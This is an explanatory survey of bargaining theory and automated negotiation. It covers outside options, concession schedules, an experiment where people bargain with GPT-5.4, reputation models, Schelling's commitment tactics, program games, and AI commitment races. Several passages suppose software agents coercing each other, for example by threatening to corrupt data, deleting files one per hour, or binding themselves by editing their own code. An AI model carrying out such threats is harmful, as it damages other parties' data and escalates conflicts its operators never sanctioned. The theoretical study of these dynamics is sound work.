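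In many cases, both impatience and the risk of a breakdown push the agents to agree. If the two pressures are equally strong, A's fallback counts for only half its value. A fallback of 30 hours then has the same effect as one of 15, and A gets 57.5 hours.

Outside options can help the weaker side more than the stronger one. In the example where A's patience brings it 68 hours and B gets 32, an outside option of 40 hours would gain A nothing but would raise B's share to 40. Someone could therefore protect B by finding it a decent alternative, even if B never takes it.

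These predictions depend on when an agent can leave. If A can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer from B, B always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked studied a market in which deals are made quickly by telephone and a bargainer can hang up as soon as the other side refuses its offer. A can then present its own offer as final. In some equilibria B believes this, and in others B treats it as a bluff.

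The evidence from people is mixed. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared two predictions in the laboratory. The first used the outside option as the fallback in Nash's solution, as economists had often done. In the second, the option mattered only if the bargainer would otherwise leave. The second prediction performed well by comparison. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first in one design. Their data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the theory predicted a larger difference.

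A further difficulty is that an outside option is often another negotiation. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers, one at a time. Suppose the buyers value the good at 100 and 60, and everyone is very patient. If nobody's behaviour depends on past rounds, the price is 60, as if the seller had an outside option of selling to the second buyer for nearly 60. Otherwise, the seller may get anything from 50 to 100.

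The price can fall to 50 if everyone expects the seller to go back to whichever buyer has just refused, because a buyer then risks little by refusing and the two hardly compete. It can rise towards 100 if the stronger buyer expects that, after a refusal, the seller will spend several rounds in fruitless talks with the weaker one. Abreu and Manea show that the price returns to 60 if we rule out both patterns by requiring that a buyer's relative chance of trading not jump after it refuses, and that the seller not approach a buyer in the hope of failing. So an agent gains from having a second buyer in reserve only if the first believes the agent will switch.

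### Conceding by the clock

To use Rubinstein's formula, an agent must know the other side's discount factor, which a program negotiating with a stranger rarely does. Many automated negotiators follow a schedule of concessions instead. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, developed such rules for programs that negotiate over services, and tested them in the management of business processes. In a common version of their time-based rule, an agent's demand at time *t*, with a deadline at time *T*, is

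opening demand − (opening demand − lowest acceptable share) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)

The number β sets the shape of the curve. If β is 1, the agent concedes at a steady pace. If β is below 1, the agent barely moves until the deadline is close and is known as a Boulware agent. If β is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early and is known as a Conceder.

Suppose an agent has 10 minutes until the deadline, opens by demanding 90 hours, and will go down to 40. The table shows its demand at three moments.

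| Time | Late conceder (β = ¼) | Early conceder (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 89.9 | 56.6 |
| 5 minutes | 86.9 | 48.0 |
| 9 minutes | 57.2 | 41.3 |

If these two meet, their demands become compatible just before the ninth minute, and the late conceder gets about 59 hours and the early conceder about 41. The early conceder makes nearly all its concessions while the other is still asking for almost everything.

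Two late conceders agree on 50 hours each after about nine and a half minutes, while two early conceders reach the same split after four. If waiting reduces the value of a deal, the late pair ends up worse off. It is also more likely to miss the deadline. With β at 1/20, two late conceders would agree less than seven seconds before time ran out, so a 10-second message delay would leave both with their fallbacks. If both had a lowest acceptable share above 50 hours, they would never agree, and neither could find this out until the end.

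A designer choosing β therefore faces a smaller version of the original problem. Conceding late works well against an agent that concedes early, but is wasteful or worse against another late conceder. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* (Baarslag, Gerding, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) describes most research on concession strategies as based on rules of thumb. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, researchers' programs bargain with one another, and the paper notes similar behaviour among the entrants, including Agent K, the 2010 winner.

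A good backup plan should make an agent's bids bolder. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, give the example of Bo, who wants to have dinner with Ace and has time to propose only one restaurant. Bo estimates how likely Ace is to accept each one:

| Proposal | Value to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected value with no backup | Expected value with a backup of 0.2 |
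|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Bo should propose fast food if there is nothing to eat at home. If there is a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, Bo should propose sushi, even though the chance of a deal falls from 90% to 20%. The meal is a fallback in this example because Bo gets it when time runs out.

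The backup also changes how much Bo should concede. If there is time for two proposals, Bo should start with sushi whether or not there is a backup. If sushi is refused, Bo should propose Italian if there is a backup, and fast food, a larger concession, if there isn't. Florijn and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, an agent can find the best sequence of bids by repeatedly adding the bid that most raises its expected result, and then making the bids in order from best to worst for itself.

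The proof assumes that Bo loses nothing by bidding and that Ace's chances of accepting are fixed, so Ace doesn't hold out for a better proposal or infer anything from the first one. An agent facing a simple program may be able to rely on this, but if Ace understood Bo's method, Ace could refuse sushi just because Italian was coming next.

### People bargaining with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested a short version of the alternating-offer game at the University of Osaka. Each pair had at most three stages to divide 100 points. The first player proposed in stages 1 and 3, and the second in stage 2. If they never agreed, both got zero. Each stage of delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

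The prediction comes from working backwards. In stage 3, the first player would take everything. In stage 2, the second player would have to offer 60 and could keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player a stage earlier, so the first player should open by offering 16 and keep 84.

The experiment had 78 participants in three groups of 26. In one group, participants bargained with each other. In the other two, they bargained with GPT-5.4, a language model made by OpenAI. In one of the AI groups, the model's points had no effect on anyone's pay. In the other, there was a 50% chance that participants would be paid according to what an AI agent had earned against someone else, so taking points from the AI could cost another person money. Everyone played ten rounds, with new partners and newly drawn roles in each. GPT-5.4 could remember earlier stages of a round but not earlier rounds.

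Hardly anyone offered the 16 points that the theory predicts. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people, 38.2 to an AI, and 38.3 to an AI whose earnings could go to a person. GPT-5.4 was no closer to the prediction, offering exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers.

Responders also departed from the theory. People refused about 15% of offers below 50 points from other people and 14% of those from the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They refused only 2% when the AI's earnings could go to a person. Refusing 40 points could not leave a responder better off, because even a counter-offer claiming all 100 points would be worth only 40 after the delay. Yet in the group where the AI's points went to nobody, people refused 18 of its 130 opening offers, and each time they then proposed a split worth less to them than the offer they had refused.

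A taste for fairness or for punishing greed could explain this, but it is harder to say why GPT-5.4 did the same. It refused 41 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counter-offer would have left it with fewer points than it had refused. It asked for only about 42 points on average, worth about 17 after the delay. It could not have been building a reputation, because it started each round with no memory of the last. Its opening offers are easier to defend, because people might well have refused an offer of 16. But the model almost always offered 40, so we can't know from this experiment how many people would have accepted less.

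First players, who held the stronger position, still earned more than second players, but their advantage was much smaller than predicted. They averaged 51 points against other people and 56 against the AI whose earnings went to nobody, while second players averaged 38 and 37. In later rounds, proposers offered less and responders became more willing to accept low offers, so both moved closer to the theory's predictions with experience. The study used 26 people in each group, one model and one prompt, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

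### The missing delays

In the Osaka experiment, 88% of the bargains ended with the first offer. That is close to the prediction of Rubinstein's model, in which all of them would, but the model does not explain the other 12%, or strikes and trade disputes that last for months. If both agents know each other's discount factors and alternatives, they can work out what they would agree to tomorrow. By agreeing today, they can divide what they would have lost by waiting, so neither has a reason to delay, even though the ability to delay affects the terms.

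Agents can delay agreement even with full information. If each round of delay reduces both sides' payoffs by the same small fixed amount, the game has many equilibria, and in some of them the agents refuse one or more offers before they settle. But this model allows almost any outcome, so it doesn't explain why a particular dispute drags on.

Most later explanations drop the assumption of full information. If B doesn't know how patient A is, A can refuse a reasonable offer to show that it can wait, and an impatient A may be tempted to do the same. A may also hold out to convince B that it never yields.

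## Holding out to be taken for an agent that never yields

A can gain from seeming stubborn only if B thinks that some agents really are. Without any such agents, both sides may still have a reason to wait, but the theory can't predict which of them gives in.

### The war of attrition

Suppose A and B have each demanded 60 of the 100 hours, and each can now only repeat its demand or accept the other's. The first to give in gets 40 hours and the other gets 60. Until then neither gets anything, and both lose by waiting. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

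Suppose each agent's rate of impatience is 0.1 a day, so a deal loses about 10% of its value each day. A would get 40 hours by giving in now, so it loses about 4 hours by waiting a day. If B gives in, A gets 60 hours instead of 40. A is indifferent between waiting and giving in if B gives in at a rate of 20% a day, because the expected gain from waiting a day is then 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours. A would give in if B's rate were lower and would certainly wait if it were higher, in which case B would have no reason to hold out.

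In general, let α be each side's demand as a fraction of the total and *r* its rate of impatience. By refusing *j*'s terms, agent *i* loses *r*i(1 − αj) per day. If *j* gives in, *i* gains the difference between its own demand and what *j* was offering, which is αi + αj − 1. The loss and the expected gain are equal when *j* gives in at the rate

λj = *r*i(1 − αj)/(αi + αj − 1)

Agent *j*'s rate depends on *i*'s impatience, not *j*'s own, because the rate has to be just high enough to keep *i* waiting, and an impatient *i* needs a better chance of winning soon. Likewise, in the demand game, each agent chose between 40 and 60 hours at odds that left the other indifferent.

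These rates don't determine which agent wins. B may give in at once because it expects that A never will, or the reverse, and there are many equilibria in between.

### A small chance of real stubbornness

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which always demands the same share and never accepts less. An ordinary agent can imitate the stubborn type by repeating its demand. An agent's reputation is the probability that the other side assigns to its being stubborn.

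A's reputation grows the longer it holds out, because an ordinary agent would have had more chances to give in. If A starts with a reputation of 10% and gives in at an overall rate of 20% a day, its reputation reaches 27% after 5 days of holding out and 74% after 10. After 11.5 days, B is certain that A is stubborn. In general, B becomes certain after −ln(*z*)/λ days, where *z* is A's initial reputation and λ is the overall daily rate at which A gives in.

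The two agents must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. If B became certain first, an ordinary B would give in immediately, since it would have nothing left to wait for. But then an ordinary A would not give in shortly before that moment, when it could collect 60 hours by waiting a little longer, and this contradicts the steady rate of giving in that keeps B waiting. So the agent that is behind has to catch up, which it can do only at the start, by giving in at once with some probability. If it doesn't give in, the other agent has reason to think it more likely to be stubborn.

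Suppose A has a 10% chance of being stubborn and B has a 1% chance. A would need 11.5 days to reach certainty and B would need 23, so B has to start at 10% as well. Imagine 100 agents in B's position, one of them stubborn. If 90 of them give in at once, the stubborn one is among the 10 that remain, and any agent still holding out is stubborn with a probability of 10%. B therefore gives in at once with probability 0.9. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the general formula for the weaker side *i*, which here comes to 1 − 0.01 × 10:

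probability of giving in at once = 1 − *z*i × *z*j^(−λi/λj)

An ordinary A can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 hours. An ordinary B can expect only 40, which it could have had by accepting A's demand immediately. The two are equally patient and make the same demand, so A's whole advantage comes from B's belief that A is more likely than B to be an agent that never yields.

Neither agent tries to end the wait by proposing 50 hours each, because in this model offering a compromise amounts to surrender. The stubborn type would never propose it, so if A did, B would learn that A is ordinary, while A would still suspect B of being stubborn. Roger Myerson showed in 1991 that an agent in A's position gives way almost at once if offers follow quickly. A would keep refusing only if it expected B to yield soon, and each day that B doesn't yield makes it look more stubborn, so there is some date by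 which A would give up. Just before that date, B would certainly hold on, since it would be about to win. A therefore has no reason to wait through those last moments and would give up earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date until A gives up immediately.

### Impatience, greed and plausibility

Patience and reputation can make up for each other. The table changes only A's rate of impatience from the example. The expected hours are for ordinary agents and are valued at the start.

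| A's impatience per day | Who gives in at once | A's expected hours | B's expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | B, with probability 97% | 59.4 | 40 |
| 0.1 | B, with probability 90% | 58 | 40 |
| 0.2 | Neither | 40 | 40 |
| 0.4 | A, with probability 68% | 40 | 53.7 |

If A's initial reputation for never yielding is 10% and B's is 1%, doubling A's impatience from 0.1 to 0.2 exactly cancels A's advantage. This is because the time an agent needs to convince the other with certainty that it never yields depends on the logarithm of its initial reputation, and the logarithm of 1% is twice that of 10%. B gains from A's growing impatience only once A would need longer than B to reach that certainty.

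A larger demand also weakens the agent that makes it. If A raises its demand from 60 to 80 hours and its impatience stays at 0.1, the race is again a tie and A's expected share falls from 58 to 40 hours. B would now get only 20 hours by giving in, so it loses little by waiting, and it would get 40 more if A gave in. B will therefore keep waiting even if A gives in at a rate of just 5% a day. Because an ordinary A gives in so rarely, holding out is weak evidence that A is stubborn, and A would have to hold out for 46 days before B was certain of it.

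Stubbornness still matters when it is rare on both sides. Suppose B is twice as impatient as A and both demand 60. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, B gives in at once with probability 90%. If each has a 0.01% chance, that probability rises to 99%. When both agents start with weaker reputations for stubbornness, those reputations take longer to build, so the agent whose reputation grows faster gains a bigger lead.

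Abreu and Gul show that if the agents can also choose which of many stubborn types to imitate, the split approaches the one Rubinstein derived from patience alone for rapid offers, which here gives A two thirds. But Rubinstein's result also depends on who responds faster. If two equally patient agents alternate offers, and one can make counter-offers in half the time the other needs, it gets twice the other's share. In the Abreu-Gul model, this advantage disappears as long as both can make offers frequently.

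The model also bears on Nash's threats, which worked only if each side was bound to carry them out. *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), describes work by Abreu and David Pearce in which the two sides can hurt each other while they bargain. As stubborn types become rare, the split approaches Nash's solution with threats, provided each side might be a type that carries out the Nash threat and insists on the Nash share. A small chance that each side is bound can therefore replace Nash's assumption that both are.

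### What waiting destroys

When the race is a tie, the agents waste, on average, at least the number of hours by which their demands overlap. With two demands of 60 and equal reputations of 10%, each ordinary agent can expect 40 hours, so delay wastes just over 20 of the original 100. With two demands of 90, it wastes 80, and the average wait for a deal rises from 2.4 days to 38. Nearly all of this loss comes from late agreement, since there is only a 1% chance that both agents are stubborn and never agree.

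The agents lose far fewer hours when their reputations are unequal. When A's reputation was 10% and B's was 1%, the expected loss was about 2 hours, because B usually gave in at once. An ordinary B gets 40 hours in either case, so A gets the hours saved.

Some disputes last because the two sides expect something to change. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model in which an event such as an election will reveal how much further delay hurts each side. Both make aggressive demands and wait for the event, each hoping the other will turn out to be unable to bear more delay. An offer of compromise doesn't help, because it gives the other side something to fall back on while it waits. In another version, the talks must end by a deadline that neither side knows exactly. Deals are then common at the very start, rare in the middle, and common again shortly before the deadline, when the harm from further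 delay rises steeply.

### Which stubborn types the other side has in mind

The delay in the worked example depends on both demands being fixed at 60. Shinsuke Kambe's 1999 model instead lets each agent choose any demand, but the agent may then become unable to lower it. If A and B are equally patient and become stuck in this way with probabilities of 10% and 1%, they demand 66⅔ and 33⅓ hours and agree immediately, so reputation still favours A. Either agent would lose the race if it demanded more and would give hours away for nothing if it demanded less.

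Slightly different stubborn types can upset the results. Abreu and Gul give a referee's example of a type that demands one amount but would accept 80% of it. If the stubborn A demands 60 but would take 48, B can offer 48. An ordinary A might refuse, because it could get 50 in normal bargaining by revealing that it is ordinary. The order and timing of offers may then matter again. Fanning and Wolitzky describe another type, which claims it will never yield but gives in after a long time. If such agents outnumber the truly stubborn ones, the other side does better to wait.

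Ordinary agents also need to agree on how common each type is. Wolitzky studied what an agent can guarantee itself without that agreement if it announces a path of demands and may become bound to it. The agent can guarantee about 30 hours if it has a 10% chance of being bound, and 18 if the chance is 1%, provided its opponent is ordinary and responds sensibly to some belief, even a mistaken one. It must start by demanding that amount and then raise its demand to make up for each day of delay. The 58 hours that A expected in the worked example depended on both sides having correct beliefs.

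Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that outside options can remove any reason to imitate a stubborn agent. Suppose the only stubborn type demands 70 hours, and each agent can leave for 33. If A convinced B that it was stubborn, B would leave, since 33 is more than the remaining 30. A would then get only 33, whereas ordinary bargaining would have given it about 50. So ordinary agents don't imitate the stubborn type, and they agree at once. In Rubinstein's game an option worth 33 wouldn't change an even split, but here it protects both agents from a bluff. If the stubborn type demanded only 60, B would have no such protection, because it would rather accept 40 than leave.

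One reason to expect some stubborn agents is that flexibility requires more sophisticated behaviour. In an evolutionary model by Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, which Fanning and Wolitzky summarise, this puts ordinary agents at a slight disadvantage, and stubborn ones never die out. If some stubborn agents demand 60%, others must demand 40%. Those demanding 40% make deals with those demanding 60%, but could never agree with newcomers demanding more, which keeps such newcomers out.

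### Stubborn robots in the laboratory

People imitate stubborn opponents when they know that some exist. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants made simultaneous demands and then decided when to give in. Some faced a computer with a fixed demand, without knowing whether their opponent was a computer or a person. These participants made the computer's demand more often than those who knew they were facing people. But many still asked for half, and agreement took longer than the model predicts.

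Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested Compte and Jehiel's argument with 392 people in Norway and Denmark, who played 2,180 games. Two players took turns proposing how to split a sum, which shrank by 10% after each round. In some groups, each person had a one in four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70%. In some, either player could also end the talks, which gave each a third of the current sum.

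When there were robots and players had no way out, people opened with a demand of exactly 70% in 45% of cases. When players had a way out, they did so in only 13% of cases, and the average delay between human players fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. Every group had an on-screen button for demanding 70%, so the button alone can't explain the difference.

The faster deals did not save a significant amount of money. People used the exit more than the theory predicts, and some took it after being offered more than a third. In the group with robots and an exit, about 11% of the sum was lost in games between people, and more than four fifths of that loss came from people taking the exit. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this largely to a dislike of getting the smaller share.

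Without robots, demands for more than two thirds made up 11% of opening demands when there was no exit and 10% when there was one. About a tenth of people therefore seem to be stubborn without prompting, but others don't seem to imitate them. Heggedal and colleagues conclude that imitation requires a shared idea of what a stubborn opponent demands, which the robots supplied. This is plausible, though they did not measure beliefs directly and had only 40 participants in each of the two groups without robots.

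Who imitates stubborn types may also depend on what players know about each other. Malik, Mihm and colleagues, in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, found that men did so more often than women did, but only when players did not know each other's gender. Pairs of men also took longer to agree than other pairs.

In ordinary haggling, people often make small concessions without giving up the rest, which the basic model does not allow. Fanning and Wolitzky note that small changes in demand did not lead to immediate agreement in earlier experiments. They also describe a 1979 experiment in which two people divided the chances of winning a prize worth three times as much to one of them. Agreements clustered at equal chances and at equal expected winnings, which required giving the person with the smaller prize a 75% chance. People may therefore be stubborn because they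 sincerely believe their demand is fair, and two people with different ideas of fairness can both be stubborn.

### Programs that others can inspect or copy

A program can bluff this way only while the other side can't tell whether it would ever yield. If B can read A's code and sees that A cannot accept less than 60 hours, an ordinary B should accept 40 at once. If B sees that A would accept 40, A's reputation for stubbornness is zero. Abreu and Gul prove that, as one side's chance of being stubborn falls to zero, an ordinary opponent can expect to get the largest share that the opponent could plausibly insist on. An ordinary program therefore has much to lose if its opponent can read its code but it can't read the opponent's. If each can see that the other would yield, neither gains by pretending otherwise, and the split again depends on patience and alternatives.

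In a model by Deepal Basak, which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe, some bargainers hold out because any share below a private minimum would leave them worse off than no deal. Fully revealing these minimums leads to immediate agreement, but revealing only partial information about them can create more waste than revealing nothing.

A large neural network is hard to understand from its parameters, but B could run a copy of A through thousands of simulated talks to see whether it ever yields. If it does, B should no longer be convinced by A's stubbornness in the real talks. Even without a copy, B might learn something from A's training. If the training rewarded only completed deals, B has reason to think that A will yield.

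Copies of the same program can also damage one another's reputations. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) studies a central agent that bargains separately with two others who can both see what it does. If the central agent gives in to one of them, the other learns that it is ordinary, and its reputation in the remaining talks drops to zero. An operator that runs the same program against many customers is in a similar position if the customers tell each other how it behaved. Giving in to one customer could then add hours to its negotiations with all the others, so it has more reason to hold out in each one. The operator could release a new version after a concession, but this would help only if customers believed the new version was less flexible than the old one.

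## Commitments that force the other side to yield

An ordinary agent that imitates a stubborn one loses its advantage if the other side discovers the bluff, but an agent that really can't concede doesn't run this risk. Schelling argued in his 1956 essay, later a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, that a bargainer can therefore win a larger share by giving up its freedom to concede: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

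### Binding oneself

Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, he can't convince her that $16,000 is his limit. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house, and if she sells, the bet costs the buyer nothing.

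The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and point out that he will get nothing if she sells for $16,000. The bet then only shifts the bargaining to the third party, unless he is hard to reach. Similarly, a spending limit binds a software agent, but the other side may ask to speak to its operator.

A commitment has to meet four conditions:

- It must come first. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever attaches them to a demand first wins, because the other side can only take the offer or leave it.
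- The other side must see it. A buyer who makes the bet in secret has tied his hands for nothing.
- The other side must believe it. A union that insists on exactly $2.07½ an hour invites the question of why it wouldn't take $2.02¼. A demand based on a principle, such as matching the cost of living, is more convincing.
- It must be hard to undo. If the other side can see a loophole, it will expect the committed side to use it. It may also look for one itself, by arguing that the commitment is ambiguous and that a concession wouldn't break it.

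None of these conditions requires wealth or strength. Union leaders who stir up their members until the members would reject a lower wage have lost control of the union, and may get a better wage because of it. But some bargainers can commit more easily than others. A union that deals with many employers can stake its reputation on not conceding, while an employer with a single plant can't.

### Threats, promises and warnings

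Suppose A tells B, "If you take more than 50 hours, I'll move my jobs to another machine." If A would prefer to move in that case, this is a warning, which only tells B about an incentive A already has. If A instead says it will corrupt B's data, even though doing so would lose A 5 hours, it is making a threat. Nash's threat model assumed that A was bound to carry out the threat, and Schelling's tactics are ways of becoming bound.

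A promise also requires a commitment to the other side. If B lets A use the machine first in return for having it in the afternoon, A will be tempted to keep it, so B won't agree without some assurance that A will hand it over. B can release A from this promise, but a threat by A would be useless if B could cancel it. Schelling points out that corporations benefit from the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to them otherwise.

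A can make a threat more credible by dividing it into smaller steps. It could delete one of B's files for each hour over 50 that B takes. A would lose little by making the first few deletions, and B would see from them that more would follow.

B can also defend itself, but only before A commits. It can act before A makes the threat, make itself unreachable, or give up the power to comply. Schelling mentions a rule at Yale that prevented instructors from changing recorded grades, so students had no reason to threaten them. An agent without permission to give away more than 50 hours has the same protection.

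### When both sides commit

Suppose that before the talks, each agent can lock in a demand for 70 hours without seeing whether the other has done so. The table gives A's hours first, then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A locks in 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If neither agent locks, either could gain 20 hours by locking. If both lock, either could gain 30 hours by staying flexible. So the game has two equilibria in which exactly one agent locks, and each agent prefers the one where it locks.

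In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B locks with probability *p*, A expects 70(1 − *p*) hours from locking and 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p* from staying flexible. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, and by the same calculation A also locks with probability 0.4. Talks fail when both lock, which happens 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the time. Each agent averages 42 hours, less than the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

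Talks fail more often when the locked demand is bigger. For a demand of *d* hours, the same calculation gives each agent a (*d* − 50)/50 probability of locking in. Raising the demand from 60 hours to 90 increases the share of talks that fail from 4% to 64% and reduces each agent's average from 48 hours to 18.

Real commitments don't always hold. Suppose a lock holds 30% of the time, and an agent whose lock fails acts as if it had never tried. Each agent does better by trying to lock, whatever the other does, so both always try, 9% of talks fail, and each agent averages 45.5 hours. If locks hold half the time, each agent tries 80% of the time and ends up locked in 40% of cases, so talks fail as often as they did with perfect locks. In this example, less reliable locks make failed talks rarer only if they hold less than 40% of the time. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that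 as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome of every equilibrium approaches a weighted Nash solution.

In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, neither side knows how strongly the other is committed. Both make demands, and each then learns only its own cost of backing down. According to the summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), the sides may fail to agree, and if a high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure.

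Failure is unavoidable precisely when few bargainers are really stuck, because a greedy demand can look safe to both sides if the other can almost certainly back down. Suppose both have demanded 70 hours, each has a 10% chance of being unable to back down, and they split evenly if both back down. In one equilibrium, agents that could back down refuse a third of the time. Each agent then refuses in 40% of cases, and 16% of talks fail, although both agents are really stuck in only 1%.

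### When both sides know what backing down costs

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) assumes instead that these costs are known. In each round of the model, both agents announce demands. If the demands clash, each agent can stick to its own or accept what the other's demand leaves it. In the simplest version, an agent that accepts incurs a fixed penalty for every hour it gives up. If both stick to their demands, they lose some time and start again.

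Suppose the penalty is 3 hours for each hour A gives up and 1 for each hour B gives up. A demands 70 of the 100 hours and B demands 50, so their demands overlap by 20. If B accepts A's demand, it gets 30 hours less a penalty of 20, which leaves 10. If A accepts B's demand, it gets 50 hours less a penalty of 60, which leaves it 10 hours below zero. A is therefore committed, and B will give way unless it expects more than 10 hours from another round. But if A had demanded 90, B would have had to give up 40 hours, and accepting would have left it 30 hours below zero. An extreme demand therefore commits both sides, because the other side would also end up with less than nothing by accepting.

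If the two know each other well enough to avoid equilibria that are worse for both, they agree immediately. Dutta's formula gives a range for A's share, shown here for two equally patient agents:

| A's penalty per hour | B's penalty per hour | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 hours |
| 30 | 10 | 73 to 76 hours |

As the penalties grow, the split approaches the ratio between them, which is 75 to 25 in the last two rows. An agent therefore gains by raising its own penalty for retreating, even though it never retreats in these equilibria.

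The side with the smaller penalty still gets something. If A expected all 100 hours, B could demand 1. A would lose 4 hours by giving in, which is less than it would lose by waiting if each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by 10%. In other equilibria, the two open with incompatible demands and lower them over several rounds. If both penalties are high enough, this can last only a limited time.

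### Programs that read each other

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Software agents might have one, if they can show each other the code that will make their decisions. In the program games that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, both players submit a program at the same time, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

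Here are four programs for the game in which each agent can lock in 70 hours:

```
LOCK(other):
    lock in 70

FLEXIBLE(other):
    do not lock

MATCH(other):
    if other's code is identical to mine: do not lock
    otherwise: lock in 70

EXPLOIT(other):
    if other would not lock against LOCK: lock in 70
    otherwise: do not lock
```

The table shows how many hours the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

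| | LOCK | FLEXIBLE | MATCH | EXPLOIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCK | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| FLEXIBLE | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| MATCH | 0 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| EXPLOIT | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Two copies of MATCH get 50 hours each. This is an equilibrium because an agent that submitted anything else would face a locked demand for 70 hours and get at most 30. The agents can thus sustain an even split, which they couldn't when neither could see what the other would do.

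FLEXIBLE gives in to any prior commitment. EXPLOIT works out what the other program would do against LOCK, and claims 70 hours for itself if the other would yield. Yielding is FLEXIBLE's best response once it faces a lock, but EXPLOIT locks only because it has worked out that FLEXIBLE will yield. When two copies of EXPLOIT meet, each correctly works out that the other would yield to LOCK, so both lock and get nothing.

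MATCH also has a weakness, because two versions that differ by a single space both lock and get nothing. A better program would examine what the other program does instead of its exact text, but two programs that do this by running each other might never finish. LOCK against FLEXIBLE is also an equilibrium, so the ability to read code doesn't by itself determine who yields. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 result that sufficiently transparent agents have individual incentives to avoid the most catastrophic failures.

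### Committing before thinking

An agent that gains by committing first has a reason to commit before it has thought the matter through. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen between agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent makes any threat it expects to benefit from. It also gives in to any credible threat if resisting would leave it worse off, even when someone has deliberately made its options bad.

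In such a race, A is first if B learns of A's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. The two would do better together if both learned more before committing, but an agent that waits to learn more risks finding that the other has already committed.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. In the earlier example where the agents had different uses for the hours, Nash's solution gave each agent 50 hours, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave A 62.5. If B follows Nash and A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, they demand 112.5 hours between them, and each regards the other as the bully.

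One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would still want to influence others who may be learning about them, and so would commit sooner than they should. Another objection is that people seldom end up in damaging fights of this kind. He replies that an AI could bind itself more firmly by altering its own code, and that some AIs might be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

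*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist such pressure by committing before simulating the other. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster. Ignoring the other agent isn't enough on its own, since two agents that ignore each other may both lock in 70. A compulsory waiting period before commitments became binding would give both a chance to withdraw, but each might then wait for the other to do so.

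### A model with two phases

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), tries to describe such races without assuming that the agents choose their programs at the same time or in a single step. He divides the interaction at a time *T*, the first moment when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs exchange demands and policies for what to do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, both carry out those policies.

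Much of the contest takes place before *T*. An agent can commit to a few constraints on its program and leave the rest open. For instance, B could commit never to accept less than 40 hours and decide everything else later. If A knows this, it can't gain by locking in a demand for 70, and B still has time to think. An agent could also leave its later decisions to a successor trained to reason in a particular way, or to one with a surrogate goal (a substitute target for threats).

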